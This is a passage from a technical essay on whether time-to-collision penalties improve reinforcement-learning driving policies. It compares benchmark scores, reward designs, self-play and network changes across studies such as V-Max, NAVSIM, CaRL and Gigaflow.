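Testing whether a TTC term reduces collisions takes many scenes when policies collide as rarely as those in V-Max. If the term cut collisions by a quarter, from 1.8% of scenes to 1.35%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 12,000 scenes per network, or fewer with a paired analysis. In 50 scenes, we would expect about one collision from either network.

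Adding more scenes does not remove the variation between training runs. If collision rates vary between runs about as much as accuracy did in the attention study, researchers would need around ten runs per reward to detect the same difference reliably, twice the minimum of five suggested earlier for the attention experiment. They would need far fewer runs to detect a larger effect, like the one Abouelazm and colleagues found.

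The test traffic should also differ from the training traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy by self-play, in which one network controls all the vehicles, with no TTC term in the reward. They then tested it among other kinds of drivers, and the table gives its rate of at-fault collisions.

| Surrounding traffic | Heavily interactive scenes | Randomly chosen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Policies trained in the same way | 0.5% | 0.3% |
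| Rule-based drivers (IDM) | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Drivers learned by imitation (SMART) | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Recorded drivers, who do not react | 21.2% | 9.5% |

The policy seems to drive almost perfectly around the drivers it encountered in training, but it crashes at least four times as often around unfamiliar ones. More training did not close the gap, even after 100 billion simulated steps.

A TTC term might help here, because a car that keeps larger margins has more time to react when another driver does something unexpected. But it might not help if the policy learns only the margins that its training traffic requires. One could find out by training policies with and without the term and testing both in all four kinds of traffic. The attention study's results can't show which happens, because its policies were trained and tested among vehicles that replay recorded movements.

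Adversarial scenes, in which another vehicle deliberately creates danger, would provide a further test. They produce many more critical moments per scene, so a comparison needs fewer scenes. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, V-Max already supports such tests through ReGentS, a method that turns real recordings into dangerous scenarios. Testing the minimal and complete policies on these scenarios would require no new training.

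## What new distortions can the term create?

A TTC term could make a car drive timidly, brake harshly, tailgate or swerve too readily. Only timidity has much direct evidence. The network trained by Distelzweig and colleagues drove more slowly with the TTC penalty switched on. The other faults follow from the way designers write the term, and nobody seems to have tested for them. There is better evidence for the broader problem that, when training maximises a sum of several terms, the total can rise while some part of the driving gets worse.

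### Settling behind slow traffic

A car that follows a lorry at the same speed has no finite TTC, so the term doesn't penalize it. To overtake, the car must speed up and may briefly close in on a vehicle in the next lane, which can incur a penalty. Whether the policy overtakes depends on how large the reward for speed is.

Tang and colleagues' reward function gives one point per metre per second at each step, up to 8 m/s, and subtracts 200 points for each step below the TTC threshold. Overtaking a lorry driving at 6 m/s gains 2 points per step, so it takes 100 steps to make up for a single step below the threshold during the manoeuvre. A policy that expects such a step should usually stay behind the lorry.

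The complete reward in the attention study gives even less reason to overtake. It does not reward speed, so moving to a faster lane gains nothing, and any TTC penalty makes staying in the current lane the better choice. Refusing to merge is less likely under this reward, because a car waiting at a junction misses 0.2 per step, while one that enters with a TTC of 1 second loses only 0.07 per step. These are predictions about the best policy, and trained policies can differ. V-Max policies with the same kind of progress term drove much farther than the human did.

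Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, found that a planner trained without human examples became timid when they rewarded only safety terms, including TTC. It rarely collided but made little progress. Adding a progress term fixed this. The passive motorway baseline of Shu and colleagues is weaker evidence, since its passivity may not have come from a TTC reward. The risk term of Abouelazm and colleagues hardly changed the average speed, so designers can apparently avoid the problem by giving progress enough weight.

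### Braking that endangers the car behind

A term that measures TTC only to vehicles ahead rewards braking regardless of its effect on the vehicle behind. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s with another car 15 m behind it at the same speed. The ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², and the driver behind brakes at the same rate one second later. The cars collide three seconds after the ego vehicle starts braking. If the ego vehicle had braked at 3 m/s² and the driver behind had still braked at 6 m/s², the gap would never have fallen below 12 m.

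The weights determine whether hard braking increases the total reward. The reward of Distelzweig and colleagues subtracts 0.1 for each step below the TTC threshold. It subtracts at most 0.033 for each step of braking harder than 3 m/s², or at most 0.067 if the jerk is also too high. Hard braking therefore increases the total reward whenever it shortens the time below the threshold enough. The attention study's complete reward, by contrast, favours early and gentle braking.

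Simulated traffic can also distort what the policy learns. In V-Max, the car behind never brakes, and the reward in Charraut and colleagues' paper penalises every collision regardless of fault, so the policy learns not to slow down. Exempting collisions that are not the ego vehicle's fault would remove this pressure, but also the only penalty for braking abruptly in front of another car. About three-quarters of the collisions of PDM, the rule-based planner in the V-Max benchmark, were not its fault. We cannot tell how many of those a human driver behind would have avoided.

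The closest evidence of harsher driving comes from Plan-R1, a planner trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a TTC term in the reward. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the nuPlan benchmark. After reinforcement learning, the average peak of forward or backward jerk rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ when the other vehicles could not react, and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ when they could. Both increases are statistically solid, but the peaks remain far below nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.13 m/s³. The reward also contained other terms, so the TTC term may not have caused the increases.

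### Tailgating and swerving

A TTC term does not penalize tailgating at matched speed, and a policy can also avoid the penalty while closing the gap if it does so slowly. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a car that gains on another at 2 m/s incurs no penalty until the gap is 3 m. It can then match the other car's speed and stay there. The short gap might even help it avoid penalties, since it leaves no room for another car to cut in and lower TTC. This could happen only in traffic that responds to gaps, not in replayed recordings.

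It is unknown whether policies trained with a TTC term follow the car ahead too closely, though the headway rewards that Delavari and colleagues list suggest that some designers do not expect TTC to prevent this. One could test it by comparing how much time policies trained with and without the term spend at a headway below one second.

Swerving can end the penalty sooner than braking if the term covers only vehicles ahead in the same lane. Suppose the ego vehicle is 14 m behind another car and closing at 10 m/s, so TTC is 1.4 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² avoids a crash but takes 2.2 seconds to raise TTC above 1.5 seconds. Steering with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² moves the ego vehicle half a lane's width in 1.1 seconds, and the other car may then no longer count as the vehicle ahead. This halves the number of penalised steps. Swerving may also be the right manoeuvre, but the term gives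 the policy no incentive to check for a car in the next lane.

The best hint of such behaviour comes from Abouelazm and colleagues, whose policy left the road more often when they added their risk term. It may have steered off the road to avoid other vehicles. However, their term covers neighbouring vehicles in all directions, so the cause would be avoidance rather than a gap in what the term measures.

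### Attention taken from the route or the road

A TTC term that draws the agent's attention to neighbours could leave too little for the route or the road. In the attention study, the route received a much smaller share of attention under the complete reward, but the TTC term may not be the cause.

The term did not appear to reduce average attention to the road. Within individual drives, however, Benabdelouahad and colleagues found that attention to the road tended to fall as risk rose. The correlation is weak, with a 95% confidence interval for its average of −0.29 to −0.003. The policy without a TTC term also shifted attention from the road to neighbours when under threat.

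A smaller share is harmful only if the car then drives worse, which could be measured by how often each policy leaves its route or the road. The study does not report these two figures separately.

### How one term can drown another

V-Max's comparison of reward functions shows that adding a term for a desirable quality can reduce that quality. When Charraut and colleagues added comfort and speed terms, comfort fell and collisions rose. The table compares these changes with the standard deviation between training runs.

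| Measure | Route and progress | Plus comfort and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1.76% ± 0.18 | 2.47% ± 0.20 |
| Road departures | 0.83% ± 0.07 | 1.12% ± 0.06 |
| Comfortable drives | 50.1% ± 3.2 | 35.0% ± 1.8 |
| Distance relative to the human | 165% ± 3 | 200% ± 4 |
| Overall V-Max score | 0.86 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.02 |

The changes in collisions and comfort are large compared with the spread between runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The larger reward apparently had no TTC term, but the comparison shows how one reward term can affect another that it competes with.

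The weights alone do not explain why speed overshadowed comfort, since a comfortable step earns 0.5 and driving at the speed limit earns only 0.3. Suppose a car accelerates from rest to a limit of 15 m/s, and the speed reward grows in proportion to speed, as the designers presumably intended. At 2 m/s², the car takes 7.5 seconds and stays within nuPlan's comfort limit of 2.4 m/s². At 4 m/s², it takes half as long but exceeds the comfort limit. Over the first 7.5 seconds, the harder start earns 5.6 more points for speed but loses 18.8 for comfort, so a policy that maximised this reward would accelerate gently.

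Training evidently did not produce that solution, perhaps because of random exploration. During training, Soft Actor-Critic varies its actions randomly, ten times per second. At that rate, a change in acceleration of more than 0.41 m/s² between steps exceeds nuPlan's jerk limit, unless the calculation smooths it out. A policy that is still exploring would therefore count as uncomfortable much of the time, even if its average action is gentle. The critic's estimates would then reflect little difference in comfort between gentle and aggressive driving. This noise affects speed much less, because random changes in acceleration largely cancel out.

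The comfort measure was also imperfect, since only 40% of the recorded human drives counted as comfortable under nuPlan's original limits. Charraut and colleagues removed one of the jerk checks, which gave unrealistic values, and the figure rose to 82%. If the reward also judges the drive as a whole, the policy earns no comfort reward for any step after a single jolt, so it then has no incentive to drive smoothly.

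A term's influence depends on its weight, on how much the policy's choices change it, and on how clearly the learner can detect that change. A TTC term is usually zero, which can weaken its influence in the last two ways. Suppose 7.5% of drives include one second with an average TTC penalty of 0.1 per step. The term then subtracts an average of 0.075 points per drive, while progress and comfort contribute up to 32. The penalty still affects the reward when it applies, but the learner encounters few such moments.

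Some newer training methods can also leave a term with no influence. They sample several plans for the same scene and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the plans pass the TTC check, or all fail it, TTC cancels out and only the other terms determine which plans the training favours.

### Training on a benchmark score that contains TTC

Many recent planners train on the PDM score (PDMS) from the NAVSIM benchmark. The planner receives a scene from a real driving log and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A controller then steers a simulated car along this path while the other road users replay their recorded movements. As *S2Planner* (2026) points out, the planner cannot revise its plan, so the score does not measure longer drives in which traffic reacts.

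*PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

- NC is 1 if the car causes no collision and 0 if it does, or 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise.
- TTC is 1 if no projected collision is imminent at any point and 0 otherwise.
- EP is progress along the route, from 0 to 1, relative to the best plan in the comparison.
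- C is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within comfort limits and 0 otherwise.

A zero in either NC or DAC makes the whole score zero. TTC is part of the average, and failing it lowers the score by 5/12, or about 0.42 points, as much as making no progress.

Raising progress from 80% to 90% adds 0.042 to the score. Because progress and the TTC check have equal weights, this gain offsets up to a 10% chance of failing the check. It also offsets a 4% chance of causing a collision. A wider margin improves the TTC score only if it turns a failure into a pass. Any distance beyond that adds nothing and may reduce progress.

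Zhu and colleagues examined what happens when planners train on such scores. They divide scoring into four stages:

1. **Execution:** the controller turns the planned path into the car's motion.
2. **Measurement:** the simulator calculates quantities such as TTC or jerk from that motion.
3. **Mapping:** each quantity becomes a subscore, often by comparison with a threshold.
4. **Aggregation:** the formula combines the subscores.

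A difference in driving can disappear at any of these stages. If it does, training has no reason to preserve the better version.

The clearest loss at the aggregation stage is driving direction. NAVSIM measures whether a car drives against oncoming traffic but gives this zero weight in the PDM score. To test the effect, Zhu and colleagues took paths that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m without changing the speed. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted paths, from 37 scenes, in which both paths passed the collision and road checks, made nearly the same progress, and had identical TTC and comfort scores. The shifted paths covered an average of 8.8 m in the wrong direction, but the average score differed by only 0.00002. If direction had been a gate like the collision check, the shifted paths would have scored about 0.80 lower.

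At the mapping stage, the comfort threshold is so lenient that planners failed it in only 0.14% of evaluations. One planner, DiffusionDrive v2, generates 800 candidate paths per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, an average of about 147 candidates tied for the top score, even though some were smooth and others zigzagged.

The controller also hides differences between plans when it executes them. Zhu and colleagues removed at least 70% of the zigzag in DiffusionDrive v2's planned positions by smoothing them, but the average score changed by less than 0.01, apparently because the controller had already been smoothing the car's motion.

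### What training on the score did to planners

Zhu and colleagues then compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD were trained on the PDM score. Qwen-Drive was trained on a similar score that gave progress a weight of 6, TTC 4 and comfort 2, plus a reward for staying near the human's path. Heading jitter is the sum, over the planned path, of how abruptly the rate of turning changes.

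| Planner | PDM score | Direction compliance | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

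ReCogDrive-2B's score rose by 0.042 while its direction compliance fell and its heading jitter more than tripled. The average peak acceleration in its plans also rose, from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak in the simulated car's motion, which the scorer uses, rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

NoRD is the counterexample because every measure in its row improved. One likely reason is that it started from a much lower score. Even after training, it scored below the imitation version of ReCogDrive-2B, so its driving could still improve in every respect. NoRD also chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which limits how strange its plans can be. Zhu and colleagues mention this explanation but did not test it.

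Searching for high scores can have a similar effect without any training. TOAD improves a planner's proposals at test time by generating variations and keeping those with the best predicted score. After one round of search, the top candidate's PDM score rose by 0.008, but its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's actual selection rule also penalises discomfort and departures from the original proposals, and it kept direction compliance higher as the search went on.

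### The TTC component, and gains that reverse

Giving TTC a large weight in the training score often barely improves a planner's TTC. In Plan-R1, TTC had half of the total weight in the averaged part of the reward. After reinforcement learning, the planner's TTC score went from 0.901 to 0.902 with replayed traffic and from 0.888 to 0.902 with reactive traffic. Neither change passed Zhu and colleagues' statistical checks, and at-fault collisions did not clearly change either. The overall score rose mainly because the car stayed on the road more often and made better progress. The other reward terms may have drowned out TTC, since Plan-R1 compares only four sampled plans at a time and most of its plans already pass the TTC check.

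Other results are mixed. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained three planners with a learned reward model that imitates the PDM components and adds two more. The planners' TTC scores changed by −0.2, +0.1 and +2.2 points out of 100, while their PDM scores all rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points. *CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the PDM score to train two networks that correct a planner's path. In a random sample of test scenes, the corrections improved the TTC result in 167 scenes and worsened it in 84.

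The most troubling results come from closed-loop tests, in which the planner replans every half second. Zhu and colleagues ran 288 scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in similar ones, and executed the plans in two ways. In one, a controller steered a simulated car along the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan put it. The table shows scores before and after optimisation, which TOAD does by search instead of training.

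| Planner | PDM score, controller | PDM score, playback | TTC score, controller | TTC score, playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.80 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.49 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.85 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.70 → 0.83 | 0.79 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.74 |
| NoRD | 0.46 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
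| TOAD | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

For both versions of ReCogDrive and for Qwen-Drive, training raised the score with a controller and lowered it under playback. The TTC score held steady or rose with the controller and fell under playback. After training, Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 scenes under playback, up from 26, and in 27 scenes with the controller, down from 66.

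In Qwen-Drive's failures under playback, most plans had the car slowing down soon. But the next plan, made half a second later, set a higher speed than the previous one had for that moment, by about 2.2 m/s on average. In one scene the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. With the controller, the average upward revision was only 0.6 m/s. When Zhu and colleagues executed a single fixed plan with playback and with the controller, Qwen-Drive's score hardly differed, so the problem seems to build up through replanning.

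These results show that a gain in the score, including its TTC part, may depend on the controller used in the test. They do not show that the trained planners would fail on a road. Playback is unrealistic because no real car follows a plan exactly, and a planner that works well with its controller may be good enough. The scenes were also short and unusually difficult, and the surrounding traffic did not react.

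### Denser scores, extra gates and closed loopholes

Designers have responded by scoring more of the drive, adding further checks and altering the reward where they know a planner can exploit it.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, closed two loopholes in their benchmark's score before using it as a training reward. The benchmark compares a plan with paths that human raters have graded, but only at three and five seconds, so a planner could match a path at those two moments and drift in between. It also uses whichever rated path gives the best result, so a planner could specialise in the easiest one. For training, they scored the plan at every second from one to five and averaged over the rated paths, giving more weight to those with higher grades. On the original benchmark, the score on unseen scenes rose from 7.70 to 8.21,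 but their new way of sampling plans contributed to this gain, so it does not show how much the altered reward helped.

The equivalent for TTC would be a gradual check instead of a pass-or-fail one. A test by Zhu and colleagues on comfort suggests that this would help only partly, since a gradual check cannot recover differences that the controller has already smoothed out. When they rescored existing plans with three gradual versions of the comfort check, DiffusionDrive v2 kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over the older version, even though its plans zigzag.

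The second version of NAVSIM adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and terms for lane keeping and for consistency between successive plans. It also tests the planner again from positions it might have reached after the first four seconds. *CLOVER* (2026) describes another change. If the recorded human failed a check in some scene, every plan passes that check there. This avoids penalising planners for faulty map data or unavoidable situations. But wherever the human came too close to another vehicle, a plan that comes much closer would still pass.

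Under the full two-stage test, the gains of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive almost disappeared, with changes between −0.008 and +0.003, while NoRD still gained 0.079. The broader score is thus better at detecting improvements that do not reflect better driving. It also seems to work as a target, at least for the behaviour it newly measures. When TOAD searched for plans that scored high on the new version, average direction compliance rose slightly instead of falling.

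The planner of Li, Chang and colleagues trained on this broader score from the start, without the exemption for human failures. It chooses among 16,384 fixed paths, all of which are scored in each training scene. It beat a comparable planner by 2.8 to 3.8 points on the two-stage test and also did well in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator. Li and colleagues take the HUGSIM result as evidence that the planner had not merely learned to exploit its reward. Their inference is reasonable, but HUGSIM's score also includes TTC, collisions and road departures, so it would miss some of the same faults.

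A car that should take a side road but drives straight on can still earn a high PDM score, because it neither crashes nor leaves the road. Chen and colleagues therefore add a check that the plan ends near the human driver's path, and they use a language model to judge whether the plan runs a red light or crosses a solid line.

Extra rewards and penalties can also change the effective penalty for failing a TTC check. Ma and colleagues added a bonus for progress that a plan earned only if it passed the collision, road, TTC and comfort checks. At 80% progress, the bonus more than tripled the points lost by failing the TTC check, from 0.42 to 1.38. The reward for progress also grew, but by less, so raising progress from 80% to 90% was worth at most about a 5% risk of failing the TTC check, down from 10%. The bonus raised the final PDM score by only 0.1 points out of 100, and with twice the bonus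 the score was slightly lower than with none.

In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues subtracted additional penalties for collisions and road departures. The penalties worsened the average of the collision and road-departure measures, raising it from 0.0567 to 0.0575 when applied to the network that corrects positions and to 0.0585 when applied to the network that corrects headings. In the second case, scenes with a collision fell from 204 to 201, but scenes with a road departure rose from 497 to 522.

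## What else makes a driving policy heed its neighbours?

Instead of adding a TTC penalty, engineers can simplify the reward and train on more data, fill the simulator with copies of the policy, change the network, or limit what the car may do. At least one policy trained without a TTC term scores as well on TTC as policies trained with one. These alternatives have their own drawbacks, though, and several of them use TTC in another form.

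### A simpler reward and more data

CaRL, the policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained in the CARLA simulator, earns reward only for completing its route:

reward = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route the car completes in the current step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 while the car drives properly and drops when the car speeds, strays from the lane centre or moves uncomfortably. Crashing, leaving the road, or running a red light or stop sign ends the episode. T also subtracts one point for crashing or running a red light.

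Jaeger and colleagues compared this with the dense reward of Roach, an older policy. At every step, the Roach reward gives the car points for being close to a desired speed, position and heading, which are calculated by hand-written rules. The outcome depended on the mini-batch size, which is the number of steps that the learner averages over in each update. The table gives the mean driving score over five training runs.

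| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small batches, the dense reward worked better, as one would expect from the usual argument for dense rewards. With large batches, the Roach policy stood still on many routes, which earns good rewards for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches smooth out the noise that would otherwise help the policy escape this local optimum. Too little training may also have contributed. The runs appear to have used the same 10 million steps, so batches four times as large meant a quarter as many updates. By the end, the Roach policy had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. However, CaRL's reward still worked with the same cut in updates.

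Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. This allowed Jaeger and colleagues to train CaRL on 300 million steps in a week on eight GPUs, and it reached a final score of 64. The best imitation planner they tested scored 62, and a rule-based planner with inside information about the test scenarios scored 73. They did not train with the Roach reward at that scale, so the fairest comparison of the two rewards is still 38 to 34.

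The Roach reward also led some policies to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. After about two million training steps, one policy stayed still when the light turned green, which let it collect the same reward during the next red phase without risking a crash. This behaviour eventually disappeared in many training runs. But a fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it, presumably because slowing down made the light more likely to turn red before it arrived.

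A TTC penalty cannot cause exactly this fault, because it never gives the car a positive reward. But it lowers the reward for driving relative to standing still, which matters if other terms, such as comfort, already reward a stationary car.

### CaRL's own TTC penalty

CaRL's reward contains a TTC penalty too. At each step, the simulator projects all road users one second ahead at constant speed, checking every 0.2 seconds. If the ego vehicle's outline would overlap another, one of the factors p drops to 0.5. It stays there for 500 steps (50 seconds) in CARLA and until the end of the scene in nuPlan.

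CaRL's TTC penalty is heavy. On a 1 km training route, a car driving at CaRL's average test speed of 16.4 km/h earns about 0.046 points per step. With the discount factor of 0.99, its future reward is worth about 4.6 points as long as the end of the route is far away. A single TTC violation halves that reward, a loss of 2.3 points. A crash loses 5.6 points, while waiting for one second loses only 0.4 because the car can still complete the route. The best policy should therefore wait up to almost seven seconds to avoid one violation. In the attention study, the maximum TTC penalty only cancels one step of progress.

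The long duration also prevents a car from avoiding the penalty by standing still. A factor on progress normally has no effect while the car is stationary, but this one still applies when the car sets off again. A second violation within the 50 seconds seems only to extend the penalty, and in nuPlan it adds nothing. The policy can't easily exploit this, since only the critic receives the time remaining.

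CaRL therefore differs from conventional rewards partly in how TTC enters the reward. Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version for nuPlan that supplements the progress reward with rewards for TTC, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, weighted as in nuPlan's own score. They also doubled the amount of training. In reactive traffic, the overall score rose from 90.6 to 93.1 and the TTC score from 92.3 to 93.3, but the collision score stayed at 97.1.

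In preliminary CARLA runs, the added rewards made the driving worse, because a car could get the full reward for TTC, comfort and speed by not moving. This was less of a problem in nuPlan, where the car starts at the speed of the human driver and other cars may hit it if it stops. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the summed version only for maximising the nuPlan score. They don't report results for any version of CaRL without a TTC penalty, so we can't tell how much its driving depends on one.

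CaRL's approach may also not suit V-Max. Jaeger and colleagues used PPO, and they warn that Soft Actor-Critic, the best-performing algorithm in V-Max, may learn less easily from a reward that gives so little local feedback.

### Self-play

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy with no TTC term. In their simulator, Gigaflow, one network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world and learns from the experience of them all. Training covered 1.6 billion km and took under ten days on eight GPUs. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, the run cost at most about $8,000.

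The reward has terms for reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, direction, forward motion, reversing, red lights and time. Only the collision penalty depends directly on other road users. It is a base amount plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. Each agent's base amount is set randomly between 0 and 3, and the weights of most other terms also vary randomly between agents. Each agent is given its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to cope with both careful and reckless drivers without being told which are which.

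Several features of this training could have the same effect as a TTC term. In self-play, traffic becomes more difficult because the surrounding drivers improve along with the policy, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also occasionally blinded up to 5% of agents to other vehicles and had up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. A policy in such traffic keeps meeting dangerous situations even after it has learned to drive well.

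The learner also skips most routine driving by discarding every step whose outcome was close to the critic's estimate, about 80% of the data on average. Surprises such as near-misses and crashes then make up a larger share of what remains, which counters the rarity of collision penalties. In a shorter test, a policy trained without this filter levelled off at a clearly lower score on one CARLA benchmark.

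Finally, Gigaflow discounts the future much less than V-Max. Its discount factor is 0.999 with steps of 0.3 seconds, so a crash three seconds ahead keeps 99% of its weight, compared with 74% in V-Max. In Gigaflow, a crash 30 seconds ahead still keeps 90%.

The trained critic rated positions near a moving car as more dangerous when the relative speed was higher, so it had evidently learned something similar to TTC from collisions alone. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also ran the deletion test that the attention study lacks, removing road users one at a time and measuring how the action probabilities and the critic's estimate changed. For example, a car speeding towards a queue at a red light lowered the critic's estimate but could leave the action unchanged if the policy had no way to reduce the danger. In another test, the policy changed lanes when a neighbour cut in. Because these scenes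 were selected, they show that the policy can take its neighbours into account but not how reliably it does so.

### How safe are self-play policies?

In a long test, the Gigaflow policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents (collisions or road departures). For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. But the test conditions favoured the policy. All 50 vehicles in each world ran the same network with cautious settings, and each perceived the others as slightly larger than they were. The researchers had also removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion.

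Tests in other simulators are more informative. In Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, or 0.4%. The team reviewed all 187 and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a rule-based car swerved into the ego vehicle or the scene began with a collision. The table compares scores on nuPlan's Val14 scenes with reactive traffic.

| Policy | How TTC enters the reward | TTC score | Collision score |
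|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a simple reward (Distelzweig and colleagues) | Not at all | 62.5 | 91.5 |
| CaRL | As a factor | 92.3 | 97.1 |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | As an added reward | 93.3 | 97.1 |
| Gigaflow | Not at all | 93.8 | 98.4 |

A policy can therefore do well on TTC without a TTC term, but self-play alone does not ensure this. The policy in the first row trained for about a tenth as many steps as Gigaflow, and all the drivers it met had the same reward, which may be why it copes so badly with unfamiliar drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's varied rewards an effective remedy, but say they require an enormous amount of training.

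*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most successes of self-play come from variants of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal strategy holds up against any opponent. Part of the difficulty with driving is that it is not zero-sum. Drivers share an interest in not colliding, so copies of one policy can settle on habits about who goes first that human drivers do not follow. *SPACeR* (2025) counters this by adding a reward from a separate model for human-like behaviour.

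In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, also without a TTC term. Their networks were about ten times smaller than Gigaflow's. The network that was better at avoiding collisions, a Transformer, trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 years for Gigaflow. It scored only 17 to 29 on three CARLA benchmarks, compared with Gigaflow's 92 to 99, but most of the gap came from traffic lights, stop signs and incomplete routes. Its vehicle collision rates on the three benchmarks were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10, broadly similar to Gigaflow's 0.07, 0.00 and 0.08.

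The reward penalised collisions but not stop-sign violations. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 of these violations. In 62%, there was no vehicle to yield to. In 24%, the car yielded but stopped before or after the sign. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had mostly learned to respond to other vehicles and ignore the sign, which is the behaviour this reward encourages.

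Self-play left other loopholes open. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team examined, the car used the oncoming lane to drive around the line that triggers the penalty.

These policies receive exact positions and speeds. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), this was true of all earlier self-play results in driving. The paper extends self-play to camera-like images, though it trains its policy with a form of imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

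### Changes to the network

A better network can reduce collisions without any change to the reward. In V-Max, changing the encoder cut collisions from 25.1% to 1.8% of scenes. Sisask and colleagues compared a Transformer with a simpler network that summarises all neighbours by keeping only the largest value of each feature. The simpler network's collision rates with vehicles were 0.16, 0.10 and 0.38, between two and eight times the Transformer's, although it had trained on eleven times as much driving. However, Gigaflow uses a similar summary step and still avoids collisions, so a larger network and more training may compensate for the simpler design.

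Some designers add a map of risk to the input. Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving*, surround each neighbour with a field of the form:

risk = ε × exp(−[(Δx²/a²)^ρ + (Δy²/b²)^ρ])

Δx and Δy are the distances along and across the road, and the other symbols are constants that set the field's strength and shape. A second field places more risk on the side where the vehicles are approaching each other. As printed, it depends on which vehicle is faster but not on how much faster. At a given distance, the risk is therefore the same whether they close at 1 m/s or 20 m/s, although the TTC would differ.

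The network receives this risk map along with a picture of the traffic. Its attention layers multiply the internal features by learned weights, so they can emphasise risky areas, but nothing forces them to. If the network could work out the map from its other inputs, adding the map doesn't change the best policy and can only make that policy easier to learn. The designer still has to set numbers by hand, but for the map instead of the reward.

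Tian and colleagues report better collision avoidance than with standard algorithms. Their system also has a new reward and a mechanism that blocks risky actions, so the comparison does not show what the map or the attention layers contribute. *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines an attention mechanism with a risk term in the reward that counts heavy vehicles as more dangerous. Comparing its policy with other algorithms likewise does not separate the effect of attention from that of the risk term.

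Another option is an auxiliary task, such as predicting where each neighbour will be a second later. Training then minimises a combined loss:

loss = driving loss + β × prediction error

The simulator soon shows how the neighbours moved, so the encoder learns something about traffic from every step with a moving neighbour, whereas collision penalties are rare. The designer has to choose β, but a poor choice cannot make timid driving earn more, because the prediction error is not part of the reward. However, a network can predict its neighbours' movements well and still ignore them when choosing an action.

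PlanTF and PLUTO, two planners that Jaeger and colleagues tested on nuPlan, both predict their neighbours' motion. In reactive traffic, PLUTO's network scored well on TTC (93.9) but only 74.6 on progress. Both planners learned by imitation, and the tests did not include versions without the prediction task, so the results do not show whether predicting neighbours' motion would help a policy trained on a reward.

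### Constraints during training

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the weight on a penalty with a limit. The engineer chooses a cost, such as the share of scenes in which TTC falls below 0.95 seconds, and the highest acceptable average, d. Training then maximises:

return − λ × (cost − d)

The multiplier λ is the weight, and the algorithm adjusts it after each round of training:

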